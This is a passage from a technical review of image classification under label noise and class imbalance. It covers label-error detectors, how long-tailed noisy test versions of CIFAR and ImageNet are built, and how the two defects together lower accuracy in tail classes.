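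The number of usable images can be smaller than the true class size, because some images of the class may be labelled as another class. In the cat and lynx example, ten of the 100 lynxes are labelled "cat". They are hard to find because they make up about 1% of the images with that label. A sample of 50 images labelled "cat" would miss all ten more than half the time.

### Automatic detectors in tail classes

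Checking 50 images in each of 1,000 classes takes 50,000 checks, which is why many people prefer to use a program to find wrong labels. Lee and colleagues tested several of these programs on images whose labels people had already checked. The table shows the percentage of labels each program misjudged, averaged over classes.

| Detector | Uses hand-checked images | Food-101N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
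| Assume every label is correct | No | 19.66 | 38.46 |
| Flag unusual images (DRAE) | No | 18.70 | 38.95 |
| Flag images whose label is not among a trained network's top predictions | No | 16.60 | 23.55 |
| Small network trained on checked images | Yes | 10.42 | 16.09 |
| CleanNet, the method of Lee and colleagues | Yes | 9.61 | 15.91 |

Flagging unusual images was hardly better than trusting every label on Food-101N and slightly worse on Clothing1M. The detectors that learned from hand-checked images did much better, and not all of them need checked images for every class. CleanNet compares an image with a summary of its class and can apply what it learns from one class to another. When Lee and colleagues withheld the checked images for 50 of the 101 food classes, CleanNet misjudged 11.02% of the images in those classes. The small network, which had checked images from every class, misjudged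 10.12% of them.

These averages do not show how well a detector works on tail classes, where many detectors may work poorly because they use the small-loss rule, which treats images that the network fits easily as correctly labelled. In *Robust Logit Adjustment for Learning with Long-Tailed Noisy Data*, Chen, Du and colleagues trained a network briefly on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors. The loss was high on mislabelled images, but also on correctly labelled images from tail classes. A detector that splits the images into low-loss and high-loss groups would therefore discard many correctly labelled tail images. Zhao and Lee (2024) point out in *Robust Visual Recognition with Class-Imbalanced Open-World Noisy Data* that tail classes are also hard to distinguish from open-set errors.

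A detector can have a low error rate and still leave a class with no images. In the class with 300 labelled images, 36 of them correct, a detector that flags all 300 as wrong misjudges only those 36, or 12%. The filter based on a network's predictions had a higher error rate on both datasets above.

Anyone using a detector to find wrong labels should check a few flagged and a few unflagged images from each tail class by hand. If many of the flagged images are correctly labeled, the detector should not remove images from that class without a person's approval.

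### Class size and class noise rate

If smaller classes are also noisier, usable images are spread even more unevenly across classes than labels are. One reason to expect smaller classes to be noisier is the earlier example, where equal error rates left "lynx" far noisier than "cat".

Zhang and colleagues assume that an image is more likely to be mislabeled as a large class than as a small one, so an individual tail image is more likely to get a head-class label than an individual head image is to get a tail-class label. In their model, an image of another class gets the label $j$ with probability $\eta n_j/n$, where $n_j$ is the true size of class $j$, $n$ is the total number of images and $\eta$ sets the amount of noise. They base this on the intuition that people who mislabel an image tend to choose a larger class, not on measurements.

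Even under this assumption, the small class is noisier. The number of wrong images that class $j$ receives is $\eta n_j(n-n_j)/n$, and it loses the same number to other classes. Its observed size therefore equals its true size, and

$$\text{class noise rate of } j = \eta\left(1-\frac{n_j}{n}\right).$$

With 900 cats, 100 lynxes and $\eta = 0.5$, 45 lynxes get the label "cat" and 45 cats get the label "lynx". The class noise rate is 5% for "cat" and 45% for "lynx". The small class would be the cleaner one only if a larger share of the wrong labels went to the large class.

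Both arguments cover only closed-set errors. Web search also adds open-set errors, which could be more common in either small or large classes. If a search engine runs out of relevant pictures sooner for rare things, as Krause and colleagues suggest, small classes will be noisier. But a class with many names is searched with more terms, which makes it larger and also raises the chance that one of the terms is ambiguous. In WebVision, the noisiest class, "lighter", has four names, and the cleanest, "tractor", has one.

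One set of measurements suggests that larger classes are noisier. In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on several datasets with ImageNet's classes and calculated its precision for each class, which is the share of images it assigned to the class that belonged there. They correlated precision with the number of training images in the class. A negative correlation means that precision was lower for larger classes.

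The correlation was −0.35 for images found by searching LAION's image-caption pairs for the class names, −0.24 for human-labelled images from OpenImages, −0.13 for LAION images chosen for their similarity to ImageNet pictures, and −0.05 for ImageNet itself. Feuer and colleagues conclude that larger classes contain more label noise.

The correlation of −0.35 between class size and precision is indirect evidence about the labels, because precision measures the network's mistakes. A network trained on uneven classes tends to predict the large ones too often, which lowers their precision even if every label is correct. The correlation is also weak, since class size accounts for only about 12% of the variation in precision.

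Similarity between classes may matter more than class size. Feuer and colleagues found that accuracy on mammal classes, many of which are dog breeds, fell from 82% with ImageNet's training images to 55% with LAION's, while accuracy on machine classes barely changed, from 35% to 34%. They suggest that searching by image similarity introduces the most wrong labels where classes look alike and the search model is already weak.

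Hand-checked images would show more directly whether the share of wrong labels varies with class size. Wang and colleagues plotted noise for six groups of people in two face datasets, arranged by the number of images per person, but they compared the datasets and drew no conclusion about how noise varies with that number. Li and colleagues measured the number of images and the share of correct ones in every WebVision category but did not compare the two. Anyone who has audited a dataset class by class can make this comparison by plotting each class's share of correct images against its observed size.

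## Building test versions with a fixed imbalance ratio and known label errors

Comparing WebVision's small and large classes cannot separate the accuracy a small class loses from having few images from the accuracy it loses from having many wrong labels, because the classes differ in both respects and some are harder to recognise than others. Only the images that people checked have reliable labels, so researchers cannot remove the errors from all 2.4 million images and retrain to see what changes.

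To build a controlled test version, researchers usually start with a dataset that has the same number of correctly labelled images in every class, such as CIFAR-100. They delete images until the class sizes reach a chosen imbalance ratio, and they give a chosen share of the images a wrong label. They can then train the same network on the balanced and long-tailed sets, each with and without label errors, to measure the effect of each defect alone and of both together. Because they know the true class of every image, they can also count how many wrong labels a detector finds in each class and how many correct labels it flags by mistake.

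Artificial errors have the drawback of being simpler than real ones. As a compromise, Wei and colleagues removed images from the first 50 classes of WebVision to create imbalance ratios of 50 and 100. This fixes the observed class sizes and keeps the real web errors, but nobody knows how many errors each class has.

### The exponential rule

Most controlled versions use the same formula for class sizes. If the $C$ classes have the numbers 0 to $C-1$, the largest class has $n_{\max}$ images and the imbalance ratio is $\rho$, then class $i$ keeps

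$$n_i = n_{\max}\,\rho^{-i/(C-1)}$$

images. The exponent is 0 for the first class, which keeps all its images, and −1 for the last, which keeps $n_{\max}/\rho$. In between, each class is smaller than the one before it by the same percentage. Wei and colleagues and many others took the rule from Cao and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to test LDAM, a loss function for long-tailed data.

For CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, class sizes fall from 500 images to 5, with each class about 4.5% smaller than the previous one. The middle classes have about 50 images each. This leaves about 10,850 of the original 50,000 images, and the 50 largest classes hold 91% of those that remain.

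The imbalance ratio compares only the largest and smallest classes, so datasets with the same ratio can differ widely in their other class sizes. Akhtar and colleagues also test step imbalance, which usually keeps half the classes at full size and cuts the rest to the same small size. For CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100, this gives 50 classes of 500 images and 50 classes of 5, or 25,250 images, more than twice as many as the exponential rule gives.

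### Uniform flips

The simplest way to add errors is the symmetric noise described earlier, also called uniform flips. If the noise rate is $\eta$ and the set has $n$ images, the number of images that carry the label $j$ is

$$\underbrace{(1-\eta)\,n_j}_{\text{correct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,\frac{n-n_j}{C-1}}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Every class has almost the same number of mislabeled images, about $\eta$ times the average class size. In the long-tailed CIFAR-100 above with a noise rate of 20%, the largest class has 21 mislabeled images and the smallest has 22. The largest class also has 400 correct images, so about 5% of its labels are wrong. The smallest has only 4 correct images, so 22 of its 26 labels, or 85%, are wrong. The observed imbalance ratio is 421 to 26, or about 16, while the true ratio is 100.

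A class of average size, about 108 images here, has a class noise rate of exactly 20%. Larger classes have lower rates, and smaller ones have higher rates.

Akhtar and colleagues use uniform flips, as do Lu, Zhang and colleagues in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) also uses them, and plots the number of correctly and incorrectly labeled images in each class for an imbalance ratio of 20 and a noise rate of 40%. With ten classes of up to 5,000 images each, as in CIFAR-10, uniform flips at those settings make about 83% of the labels in the smallest class wrong, compared with 15% in the largest.

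Measured rates agree with the formula. *CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports how many labels were wrong before its method corrected them. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and a noise rate of 50%, 36.0% of labels were wrong in head classes, 56.9% in medium classes and 72.8% in tail classes. With the 100 classes divided into thirds, the formula gives about 36%, 55% and 73%. The small difference in the medium classes may come from a slightly different division of the classes.

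Some papers use asymmetric noise instead, where all the mislabeled images from each class go to one other class. The effect on a tail class then depends on which class its mislabeled images come from. Suppose the smallest class in a long-tailed CIFAR-10 has 50 images and the noise rate is 20%, so the class loses 10 of its own images to another label. If its mislabeled images come from the largest class, it gains 1,000 of them, and 96% of the images with its label are wrong. If they come from the second-smallest class, which has 83 images, it gains about 17, and 29% are wrong.

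### Flips in proportion to class size

Like Zhang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues assume that wrong labels tend to come from common classes. They give an image of class $i$ the wrong label $j$ with probability

$$T(i,j) = \eta\,\frac{n_j}{n-n_i}.$$

The fraction is the share of class $j$ among all images outside class $i$, so larger classes receive more of the mislabeled images. In the CIFAR-100 example, the smallest class loses one image and gains about one, while the largest loses 100 and gains about 98. The class noise rate ranges from 19.6% in the largest class to 20.4% in the smallest, and the observed imbalance ratio is 99.

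This even spread depends on having many classes. In CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class holds 40% of the images. Mislabeled images from this class can only go to the other nine classes, which are all smaller. At a noise rate of 20%, the class noise rate is about 15% in the largest class and 26% in the smallest, and the observed ratio falls to about 88.

For plain training on CIFAR-100, the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report match those of Wei and colleagues at most settings the two share, which suggests that they built their sets in the same way. Li and colleagues' main table for CARE, under what they call joint noise, gives the same plain-training accuracies rounded to one decimal place. On sets of this kind, about half of the labels in every group are wrong at a noise rate of 50%. The measured rates of 36.0%, 56.9% and 72.8% do not fit that pattern, so the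 older methods in the table may not have been tested on a tail in which 73% of labels were wrong.

### Wrong images from the web

Both kinds of flip produce only closed-set errors. Yi, Tang and colleagues built three test sets with more realistic errors for *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution*, using images mislabelled by a search engine or by people.

The first, ImageNet-NLT, starts from Mini-ImageNet. Yi and colleagues added more correctly labelled ImageNet images, then replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the images in each class with mislabelled web images that Jiang and colleagues had collected. They call these red errors. For comparison, they made a second version with blue errors, giving random wrong labels to the same share of images in each class. After adding the errors, they cut the classes down with the exponential rule to an imbalance ratio of 20. The result has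 31,817 training images, which implies a largest class of about 1,000 images and a smallest of about 50.

The replacement rate is the same for every class, so the class noise rates are about the same. At a noise rate of 20%, the smallest class has about 10 wrong images out of 50, and the observed imbalance ratio is 20. The red and blue versions differ only in the kind of error, so comparing them shows how much that difference matters. Nearly every method that Yi and colleagues tested was more accurate with red errors than with blue ones.

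The other two sets, Food101-NLT and Animal10-NLT, are built from Food-101N and Animal-10N, which already contain real label errors. Yi and colleagues therefore only had to shrink some classes to reach imbalance ratios from 20 to 200. They list 17,023 images for Animal10-NLT, which is exactly what the exponential rule gives for ten classes, a largest class of 5,000 and a ratio of 20. The versions with higher ratios must be smaller, with about 11,200 images at a ratio of 200.

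The paper's overview table gives a noise rate of about 8.0% for Food101-NLT and about 18.4% for Animal10-NLT, but the figures seem to be swapped. The paper's text gives an estimated noise rate of 8% for Animal-10N and later attributes some results on Animal10-NLT to that low rate. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* also lists 8% for Animal-10N and an estimated 20% for Food-101N. Food101-NLT is therefore probably the noisier set.

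Even in the right order, the noise figures describe the original datasets as a whole. Cutting the classes to different sizes changes how much each one counts toward the total, so the long-tailed set may have a different noise rate. The figures also don't give the noise rate of any tail class. For Food-101N, a researcher can estimate these rates from the human-checked images before deciding which classes to make small.

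### Tail-to-head flips

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, argue that label errors run mostly from rare classes to common ones, a pattern they call tail-to-head noise. To simulate it, they leave the largest class's labels correct and pick a random share of the remaining images. They give each picked image the label of a class larger than its own, with every larger class equally likely.

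Mislabeling images only as larger classes makes the imbalance worse. On CIFAR-100, the true imbalance ratio of 10 became an observed ratio of 15, 20, 30 and 40 at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. On CIFAR-10, it became 12, 15, 20 and 25 at the same rates. At 40% noise on CIFAR-100, the smallest class loses 20 of its 50 images and gains none, because no class is smaller. The largest class keeps all 500 of its images and gains about 750 from the other 99 classes, which leaves it with about 1,250, some 40 times as many as the smallest.

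Noise rates across classes follow the reverse of the order that uniform flips produce. About 60% of the labels in the largest class are wrong, about 23% in a class in the middle of the list, and none in the smallest. However, two-fifths of the images that truly belong to the smallest class are now labeled as larger classes, so the network is trained to assign them to those classes.

Evidence that label errors follow this pattern is limited. Chen and colleagues point to chest X-rays, where doctors may mistake a rare disease for a common one. They also had a model relabel a long-tailed CIFAR-100, which made the class sizes more uneven. Neither case involves web search. The weak correlation that Feuer and colleagues found in LAION images fits the pattern better than it fits uniform flips.

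The table compares the designs on CIFAR-100 with a true imbalance ratio of 100 and a noise rate of 20%. For the web images, the assumptions are that a fifth of the images in each class are mislabeled and that the largest class has 500 images in total.

| How the errors arise | Largest class | Smallest class | Observed imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 400 correct, 21 wrong | 4 correct, 22 wrong | 16 |
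| Flips in proportion to class size | 400 correct, 98 wrong | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 99 |
| Wrong web images in a fixed share of each class | 400 correct, 100 wrong | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 100 |
| Tail-to-head flips | 500 correct, 309 wrong | 4 correct, 0 wrong | about 200 |

The smallest class has four correctly labeled images in every row, but the number of mislabeled ones ranges from none to 22, and the size of the class relative to the others also changes. If a paper reports only "CIFAR-100, ratio 100, 20% noise", it could have used any of these sets.

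### Intrinsic and observed imbalance

Lu and colleagues call a dataset intrinsically long-tailed if its true class sizes are long-tailed, regardless of its labels. They build their test versions by first removing images from classes and then adding label errors, so the imbalance ratio they choose describes the true class sizes. The class sizes counted from the noisy labels may be much more even, and a class with few images that truly belong to it may no longer look like a tail class.

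Uniform flips bring the observed class sizes closer together but don't change their order unless the labels are almost entirely random. Asymmetric errors can change the order. Suppose three classes have 500, 160 and 50 images, and 40% of the images in each get a wrong label. If all 200 errors from the largest class go to the smallest, the smallest class has 30 correct and 200 wrong images, an observed size of 230. The middle class has 96 images left if it receives no errors. Someone counting labels would conclude that the middle class is the rarest and favour it in training, although it has more than three times as many correct images as the smallest class.

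Lu and colleagues also built versions with more realistic errors. For one group, they reduced the class sizes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the true labels, then replaced those labels with ones assigned by human annotators. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced these human labels, including three sets for CIFAR-10 with about 9%, 18% and 40% wrong labels. Lu and colleagues used labels with a noise rate of about 40%. Annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so these errors are less random than uniform flips. But the annotators labeled the balanced datasets, so their mistakes do not depend on how rare a class is in the cut-down version.

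Another version adds mislabeled web images to a Mini-ImageNet that is already long-tailed, whereas Yi and colleagues added the web images first. The order affects both the noise rate of each class and the observed imbalance ratio. If 100 mislabeled web images go into every class, a class with 500 correctly labeled images has a class noise rate of 17%, and a class with 50 has one of 67%. The observed ratio is then 600 to 150, or 4, instead of the true ratio of 10.

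Reducing class sizes after adding label errors fixes the observed imbalance ratio, but the true ratio may be lower. In the blue version of ImageNet-NLT with a 20% noise rate, the smallest class has 50 images, 40 of them labelled correctly. About 64 more images of this class remain in the dataset under other labels, so its true size is about 104. The largest class has a true size of roughly 860, so the true ratio is about 8, while the observed ratio is 20.

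This effect can be much larger when two classes are easy to confuse, as in Animal-10N. Suppose 8% of the 5,000 images labelled "cat" show lynxes, and 8% of those labelled "lynx" show cats. If a researcher keeps every "cat" image but only 50 "lynx" images, the training set has 46 lynxes labelled "lynx" and almost nine times as many, 400, labelled "cat".

Papers do not always specify whether they calculate the imbalance ratio from true or observed classes. Hong and colleagues, for example, define it by the number of samples in each class without saying which they mean. The notation also varies. Lu and colleagues define the ratio as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, but their tables list it as 0.1 or 0.01, where most papers would write 10 or 100.

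### What else changes with the settings

A higher imbalance ratio usually means a smaller dataset, because the exponential rule keeps the largest class at full size and deletes images from all the others. With uniform flips, a higher ratio also makes the tail classes noisier, even if the noise rate stays the same. The table shows both effects for CIFAR-100 with a noise rate of 20%.

| True imbalance ratio | Images in total | Smallest class before errors | Wrong labels in the smallest class |
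|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 500 | 20% |
| 10 | about 19,600 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | about 12,600 | 10 | 76% |
| 100 | about 10,850 | 5 | 85% |

If accuracy falls when the imbalance ratio rises from 10 to 100, the cause may be the skew, the loss of almost half the images, or much noisier labels in the tail classes. To separate the first two, a researcher can also train on a balanced set of the same total size, which is about 108 images per class at a ratio of 100. Tang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ImageNet. If there are many classes, the researcher can keep class noise rates steady as the ratio changes by flipping labels into each class in proportion to its size.

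Another problem is that scripts often assign sizes in the order in which the dataset lists its classes. Wei and colleagues, for example, count the first two classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and automobiles) as "many" and the last three (horses, ships and trucks) as "few". Low accuracy on trucks might come from having few trucks or from their resemblance to automobiles, which are common. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed or shuffled would show which explanation is right, because each class would be large in some runs and small in others. The order matters even more with asymmetric errors, since it determines whether a tail class receives mislabeled images from a large class or a small one.

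Chance also has a strong effect on the smallest classes. If each of five images has a 20% chance of a wrong label, all five keep their correct labels about a third of the time, and at least two get wrong labels about a quarter of the time. Yi and colleagues' smallest ImageNet-NLT class should have 10 wrong images out of 50 at a noise rate of 20%, but if the cut is random, the number could easily range from 5 to 15. Researchers should repeat the random steps several times, or at least report how many correct images each tail class has. Akhtar and colleagues average three runs on long-tailed sets without label errors.

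Finally, the labels used to choose settings, such as when to stop training, have to be correct. If a researcher set aside a tenth of the noisy training set for this purpose in the uniform-flip example, two or three of those images would have the smallest class's label, and most likely all of those labels would be wrong.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on when training stops. Wei and colleagues report both the best test accuracy during training and the test accuracy at the end. For plain training on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and a noise rate of 50%, the best was 63.25% and the final was 48.39%. Finding the best stopping point requires correctly labelled images, so the final accuracy is closer to what a user without them would get.

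Some methods also need correctly labelled images for training. MW-Net, which learns how much weight to give each training image, uses 1,000 of them, spread equally over the classes. For CIFAR-100, that is 10 per class, twice as many as the smallest class has in the training set at an imbalance ratio of 100. Comparing MW-Net with another method is therefore fair only if that method may also train on these images.

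## How much accuracy tail classes lose when both defects are present

Plain training does not correct for class imbalance or label noise, so results on controlled versions of a dataset show how much the two defects lower accuracy before any remedy is applied. The table lists the accuracy, in percent, that Wei and colleagues measured on balanced test sets after plain training on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with labels flipped in proportion to class size.

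| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | No label noise | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.8 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 77.4 | 63.6 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 56.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 38.9 | 26.2 | 14.2 |

The two columns with label noise give the best test accuracy reached during training. Wei and colleagues do not say whether the column without noise does the same.

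On CIFAR-100, raising the imbalance ratio from 10 to 100 lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points when all labels are correct. Making half the labels wrong lowers it by 29 points at a ratio of 10. With both changes, accuracy falls from 56.3% to 14.2%. Accuracies on CIFAR-10 are higher because it has only ten classes and ten times as many images in its largest class, but both changes together still cut them by more than half.

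The CARE paper by Li and colleagues reports plain-training accuracy on CIFAR-100 in smaller steps, with noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. At an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy is 31.8%, 26.2%, 21.8%, 17.9% and 14.2%, respectively. At a ratio of 10, it is 48.5%, 43.3%, 37.4%, 32.9% and 26.2%. Compared with the noise-free figures above, the first 10% of wrong labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 8 points, and each further 10% lowers it by about 4 to 7.

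Low noise rates therefore substantially reduce accuracy when a network is trained from scratch. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) describes their effect as relatively small, but its evidence comes from fine-tuning CLIP, which had already learned from millions of captioned images.

On ImageNet-LT, Wei and colleagues measured 28.2% accuracy with 20% label noise and 17.8% with 50% noise, a relative loss of 37%. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in noise causes a relative loss of 38% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 46% at a ratio of 100.

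### Whether the defects compound

Researchers often describe label noise and class imbalance as making each other worse. If they do, label noise should lower accuracy more on a dataset with a high imbalance ratio than on one with a low ratio. Whether it does depends on whether one measures the loss in percentage points or as a share of the accuracy without noise.

On CIFAR-100, 20% label noise lowers accuracy by 13.0 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and by 12.7 points at a ratio of 100. Because noise-free accuracy is lower at a ratio of 100, the loss rises from 23% to 33% of that accuracy, so the defects compound only when the loss is measured as a share. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, the loss grows on both scales, from 23.5 points (27%) at a ratio of 10 to 33.1 points (46%) at a ratio of 100.

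One can compare all four cases by applying the accuracy loss from label noise at an imbalance ratio of 10 to the noise-free accuracy at a ratio of 100, first as the same number of percentage points and then as the same proportion. If the measured accuracy with noise at a ratio of 100 is lower than both results, the defects compound on either scale.

| Dataset and noise rate | Expected at ratio 100, same points lost | Expected at ratio 100, same share lost | Measured at ratio 100 |
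|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 60.7 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 48.3 | 52.4 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 25.8 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 9.5 | 18.6 | 14.2 |

Only CIFAR-10 with 50% noise passes this test. In the other three cases, the measured accuracy lies between the two expected values, so label noise lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points at the higher imbalance ratio, but by a larger proportion.

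Measuring the loss in percentage points can hide compounding when the noise is heavy, because accuracy cannot fall much below what random guessing would give. The CIFAR-100 network has only 38.9 points to lose at a ratio of 100, compared with 56.3 at a ratio of 10. Measuring the loss as a share of starting accuracy can suggest compounding even when noise adds the same number of mistakes in both datasets, because any fixed loss in points is a larger share of a lower starting accuracy. Points show how many more pictures the classifier will get wrong, while shares show how much of its original accuracy remains.

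The results for CIFAR-10 also depend on when training stops. At a ratio of 100 and a noise rate of 50%, accuracy peaked at 38.7% and ended at 27.1%. With 20% noise, it ended at 54.2%, below both expected values recalculated from final accuracies (58.9% and 61.2%). By final accuracy, the defects therefore compound on CIFAR-10 even at the lower noise rate. On CIFAR-100, the best and final accuracies differ by at most 1.4 points, so the stopping point matters little.

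Other experiments support the difference between the two datasets. In *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, when the noise rate rises from 30% to 50%, plain-training accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 7.2 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and by 14.2 points at a ratio of 100. These figures are not exact, since the paper lists 65.2% for a setting in which Wei and colleagues measured 63.3%, but a 1.9-point discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the two drops.

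Hong and colleagues used a different network and uniform flips, which make tail classes much noisier than head classes. Raising the noise rate from 40% to 60% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 10.5 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and by 19.8 points at a ratio of 100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 10.9 points (a relative drop of 32%) at a ratio of 10, but by only 6.5 points (29%) at a ratio of 100. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the network already recognised so few images from the smallest classes at 40% noise that its accuracy on them could not fall much further.

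In all these comparisons, the exponential rule leaves fewer images at a higher imbalance ratio, so label noise might lower accuracy more simply because the dataset is smaller. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) avoids this in a two-class experiment by subsampling the classes to create datasets with different imbalance but the same total number of images. It compares models trained on correct labels with models trained on noisy labels, using two scores that measure how well a model ranks images of a class above other images. The gap between the two models widened as the imbalance grew.

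This is better evidence that class imbalance itself makes label noise more harmful, at least with two classes. However, the test data were as imbalanced as the training data, and both scores depend on how common a class is in the test set, so the effect on balanced accuracy may differ in size.

### Accuracy in head and tail classes

On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and a noise rate of 50%, the network that Wei and colleagues trained had 0.04% accuracy on the few group. This is below the 1% that random guessing would get, because the network almost never predicted those classes. The many group has only about 35 of the 100 classes but accounted for about 80% of the correct predictions.

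The table compares this result with two others for plain training on CIFAR-100, but the groups are not identical. Wei and colleagues define them by number of images. Hong and colleagues put the largest 30 classes in the first group and the smallest 30 in the last. Chen and colleagues do not say how many classes are in each group.

| Experiment | Imbalance ratio | Noise rate | Large classes | Middle classes | Small classes |
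|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, flips in proportion to class size | 100 | 50% | 32.1 | 7.9 | 0.04 |
| Hong and colleagues, uniform flips | 10 | 40% | 46.8 | 31.4 | 16.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, uniform flips | 10 | 60% | 35.3 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, tail-to-head flips | 10 | 40% | 48.7 | 41.3 | 28.2 |

At an imbalance ratio of 10, the smallest class still starts with 50 images, and the network learns something about it even with 60% noise. In the two rows from Hong and colleagues, when the noise rate rose from 40% to 60%, the large classes lost 11.5 points, the middle classes 14.2 and the small classes 10.0. The small classes lost the fewest points because they had less accuracy to lose, but the drop was 59% of their accuracy at 40% noise, compared with 25% for the large classes.

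Weighted by the number of classes, these group accuracies average 31.7% and 19.6%, but the same paper lists overall accuracies of 34.5% and 23.6%. This difference of 3 to 4 points is much smaller than the gap of about 30 points between large and small classes, so the order of the groups is probably right even if the exact figures are not.

The results from Chen and colleagues are less reliable. They report an overall accuracy of 35.9% for plain training in this table but 34.6% for the same setting elsewhere. For another method, the overall accuracy is higher than the accuracy of any of its three groups, which is impossible.

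If their figures are roughly correct, the direction of the label errors matters a great deal for small classes. Accuracy on these classes is 28.2% under tail-to-head flips, which add no wrong images to the smallest class, and 16.9% under uniform flips. Overall accuracy is almost the same in both cases, at 34.6% and 34.5%, so it doesn't show the difference.

### Random flips and wrong web images

Most of the experiments above use artificial label errors. ImageNet-NLT allows a comparison with real ones because its two versions, both with an imbalance ratio of 20, differ only in the kind of error. The table gives the accuracy Yi and colleagues measured for plain training of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch.

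| Noise rate | Random flips | Wrong web images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.8 | 54.4 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 40.7 | 50.2 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 34.8 | 46.9 | 12.1 |

Web errors lowered accuracy much less than random flips did at every noise rate. The network was more accurate with 30% wrong web images than with 10% random flips. Raising the noise rate from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy by 11.0 points with random flips and 7.5 points with web images, so the gap widened.

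Yi and colleagues do not report a noise-free result, but the two versions would be the same dataset if neither had errors. If the wrong web images did not improve accuracy, the noise-free accuracy is at least 54.4%. The first 10% of random flips therefore lowered accuracy by at least 8.6 points, more than either of the next two increases in the flip rate. The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar.

Yi and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because many of the mislabeled images are open-set errors, and because they share more visual features with the class whose label they carry. For example, a search for "lynx" might return a drawing of a lynx or a photograph of its habitat, and the network can still learn something about lynxes or their usual surroundings from such pictures.

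Open-set errors matter less partly because the test set contains no images from outside the dataset's classes. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "lynx", the network learns to misclassify pictures that look like cats, and the test set contains cats. If a zoo map is labeled "lynx", the network learns something false about maps, but no test image is a map. Random flips always produce errors of the first type. Yi and colleagues offer their explanation as a belief and did not test it separately, for example by comparing open-set and closed-set web errors at the same noise rate.

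Human labeling errors are not always milder than artificial ones. Hong and colleagues trained the same network on three kinds of label error, each at a noise rate of about 40%. The human annotators chose from the dataset's own classes, so all their mistakes are closed-set errors.

| Kind of error | CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 10 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
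| Uniform flips | 71.7 | 47.8 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Asymmetric flips | 62.9 | 44.6 | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| Human mistakes | 63.4 | 49.9 | 38.1 | 29.3 |

On CIFAR-100, human labeling mistakes lowered accuracy less than either uniform or asymmetric flips. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 10, they lowered it about as much as asymmetric flips and 8 points more than uniform flips. Only one of the four columns in Hong and colleagues' plain-training results supports their statement that real label errors are usually harder for a model than artificial ones. Asymmetric flips lowered accuracy more than uniform flips in every column.

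Web label errors can also greatly lower accuracy at high enough rates. On a long-tailed Mini-ImageNet with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% mislabeled web images, Hong and colleagues measured 31.5% accuracy for plain training. Yi and colleagues measured 46.9% at 30% noise, but the datasets differ in size and construction, so the extra noise is not the only possible cause of the gap. Both papers by Li, Ling and colleagues list 31.5% for imbalance ratios of both 10 and 100. One of those entries is probably a copying mistake, since a tenfold increase in imbalance is unlikely to leave accuracy unchanged.

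When Yi and colleagues raised the imbalance ratio from 20 to 100 on their other two test sets, the accuracy of plain training fell from 57.2% to 44.7% on Food101-NLT and from 66.1% to 53.0% on Animal10-NLT. The drops are nearly equal, at 12.5 and 13.1 points, although the noise rate of Food101-NLT is probably more than twice that of Animal10-NLT. Neither dataset has a version with fully correct labels, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the low accuracy comes from label noise.

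## Why wrong labels damage a tail class more

A closed-set error affects two classes. When a photograph of a cat carries the label "lynx", the lynx class gains a wrong image and the cat class loses a correct one. Closed-set errors can therefore damage a tail class in two ways: images of other classes carry its label, and its own images carry the label of another class, usually a larger one.

### Other classes' images under the tail label

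In the long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% uniform flips, the largest class has 400 correct images and 21 wrong ones, while the smallest has 4 correct and 22 wrong. Training treats correct and wrong images under a label alike. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $k$, an image with the label $\tilde y$ pushes the score of class $k$ up or down in proportion to

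$$\mathbf{1}[k=\tilde y]-p_k,$$

where the first term is 1 if $k$ is the image's label and 0 otherwise. Each image therefore raises the score of its label, for itself and for pictures with similar features, and lowers all the other scores. Most of the images that raise the score of the smallest class show something else.

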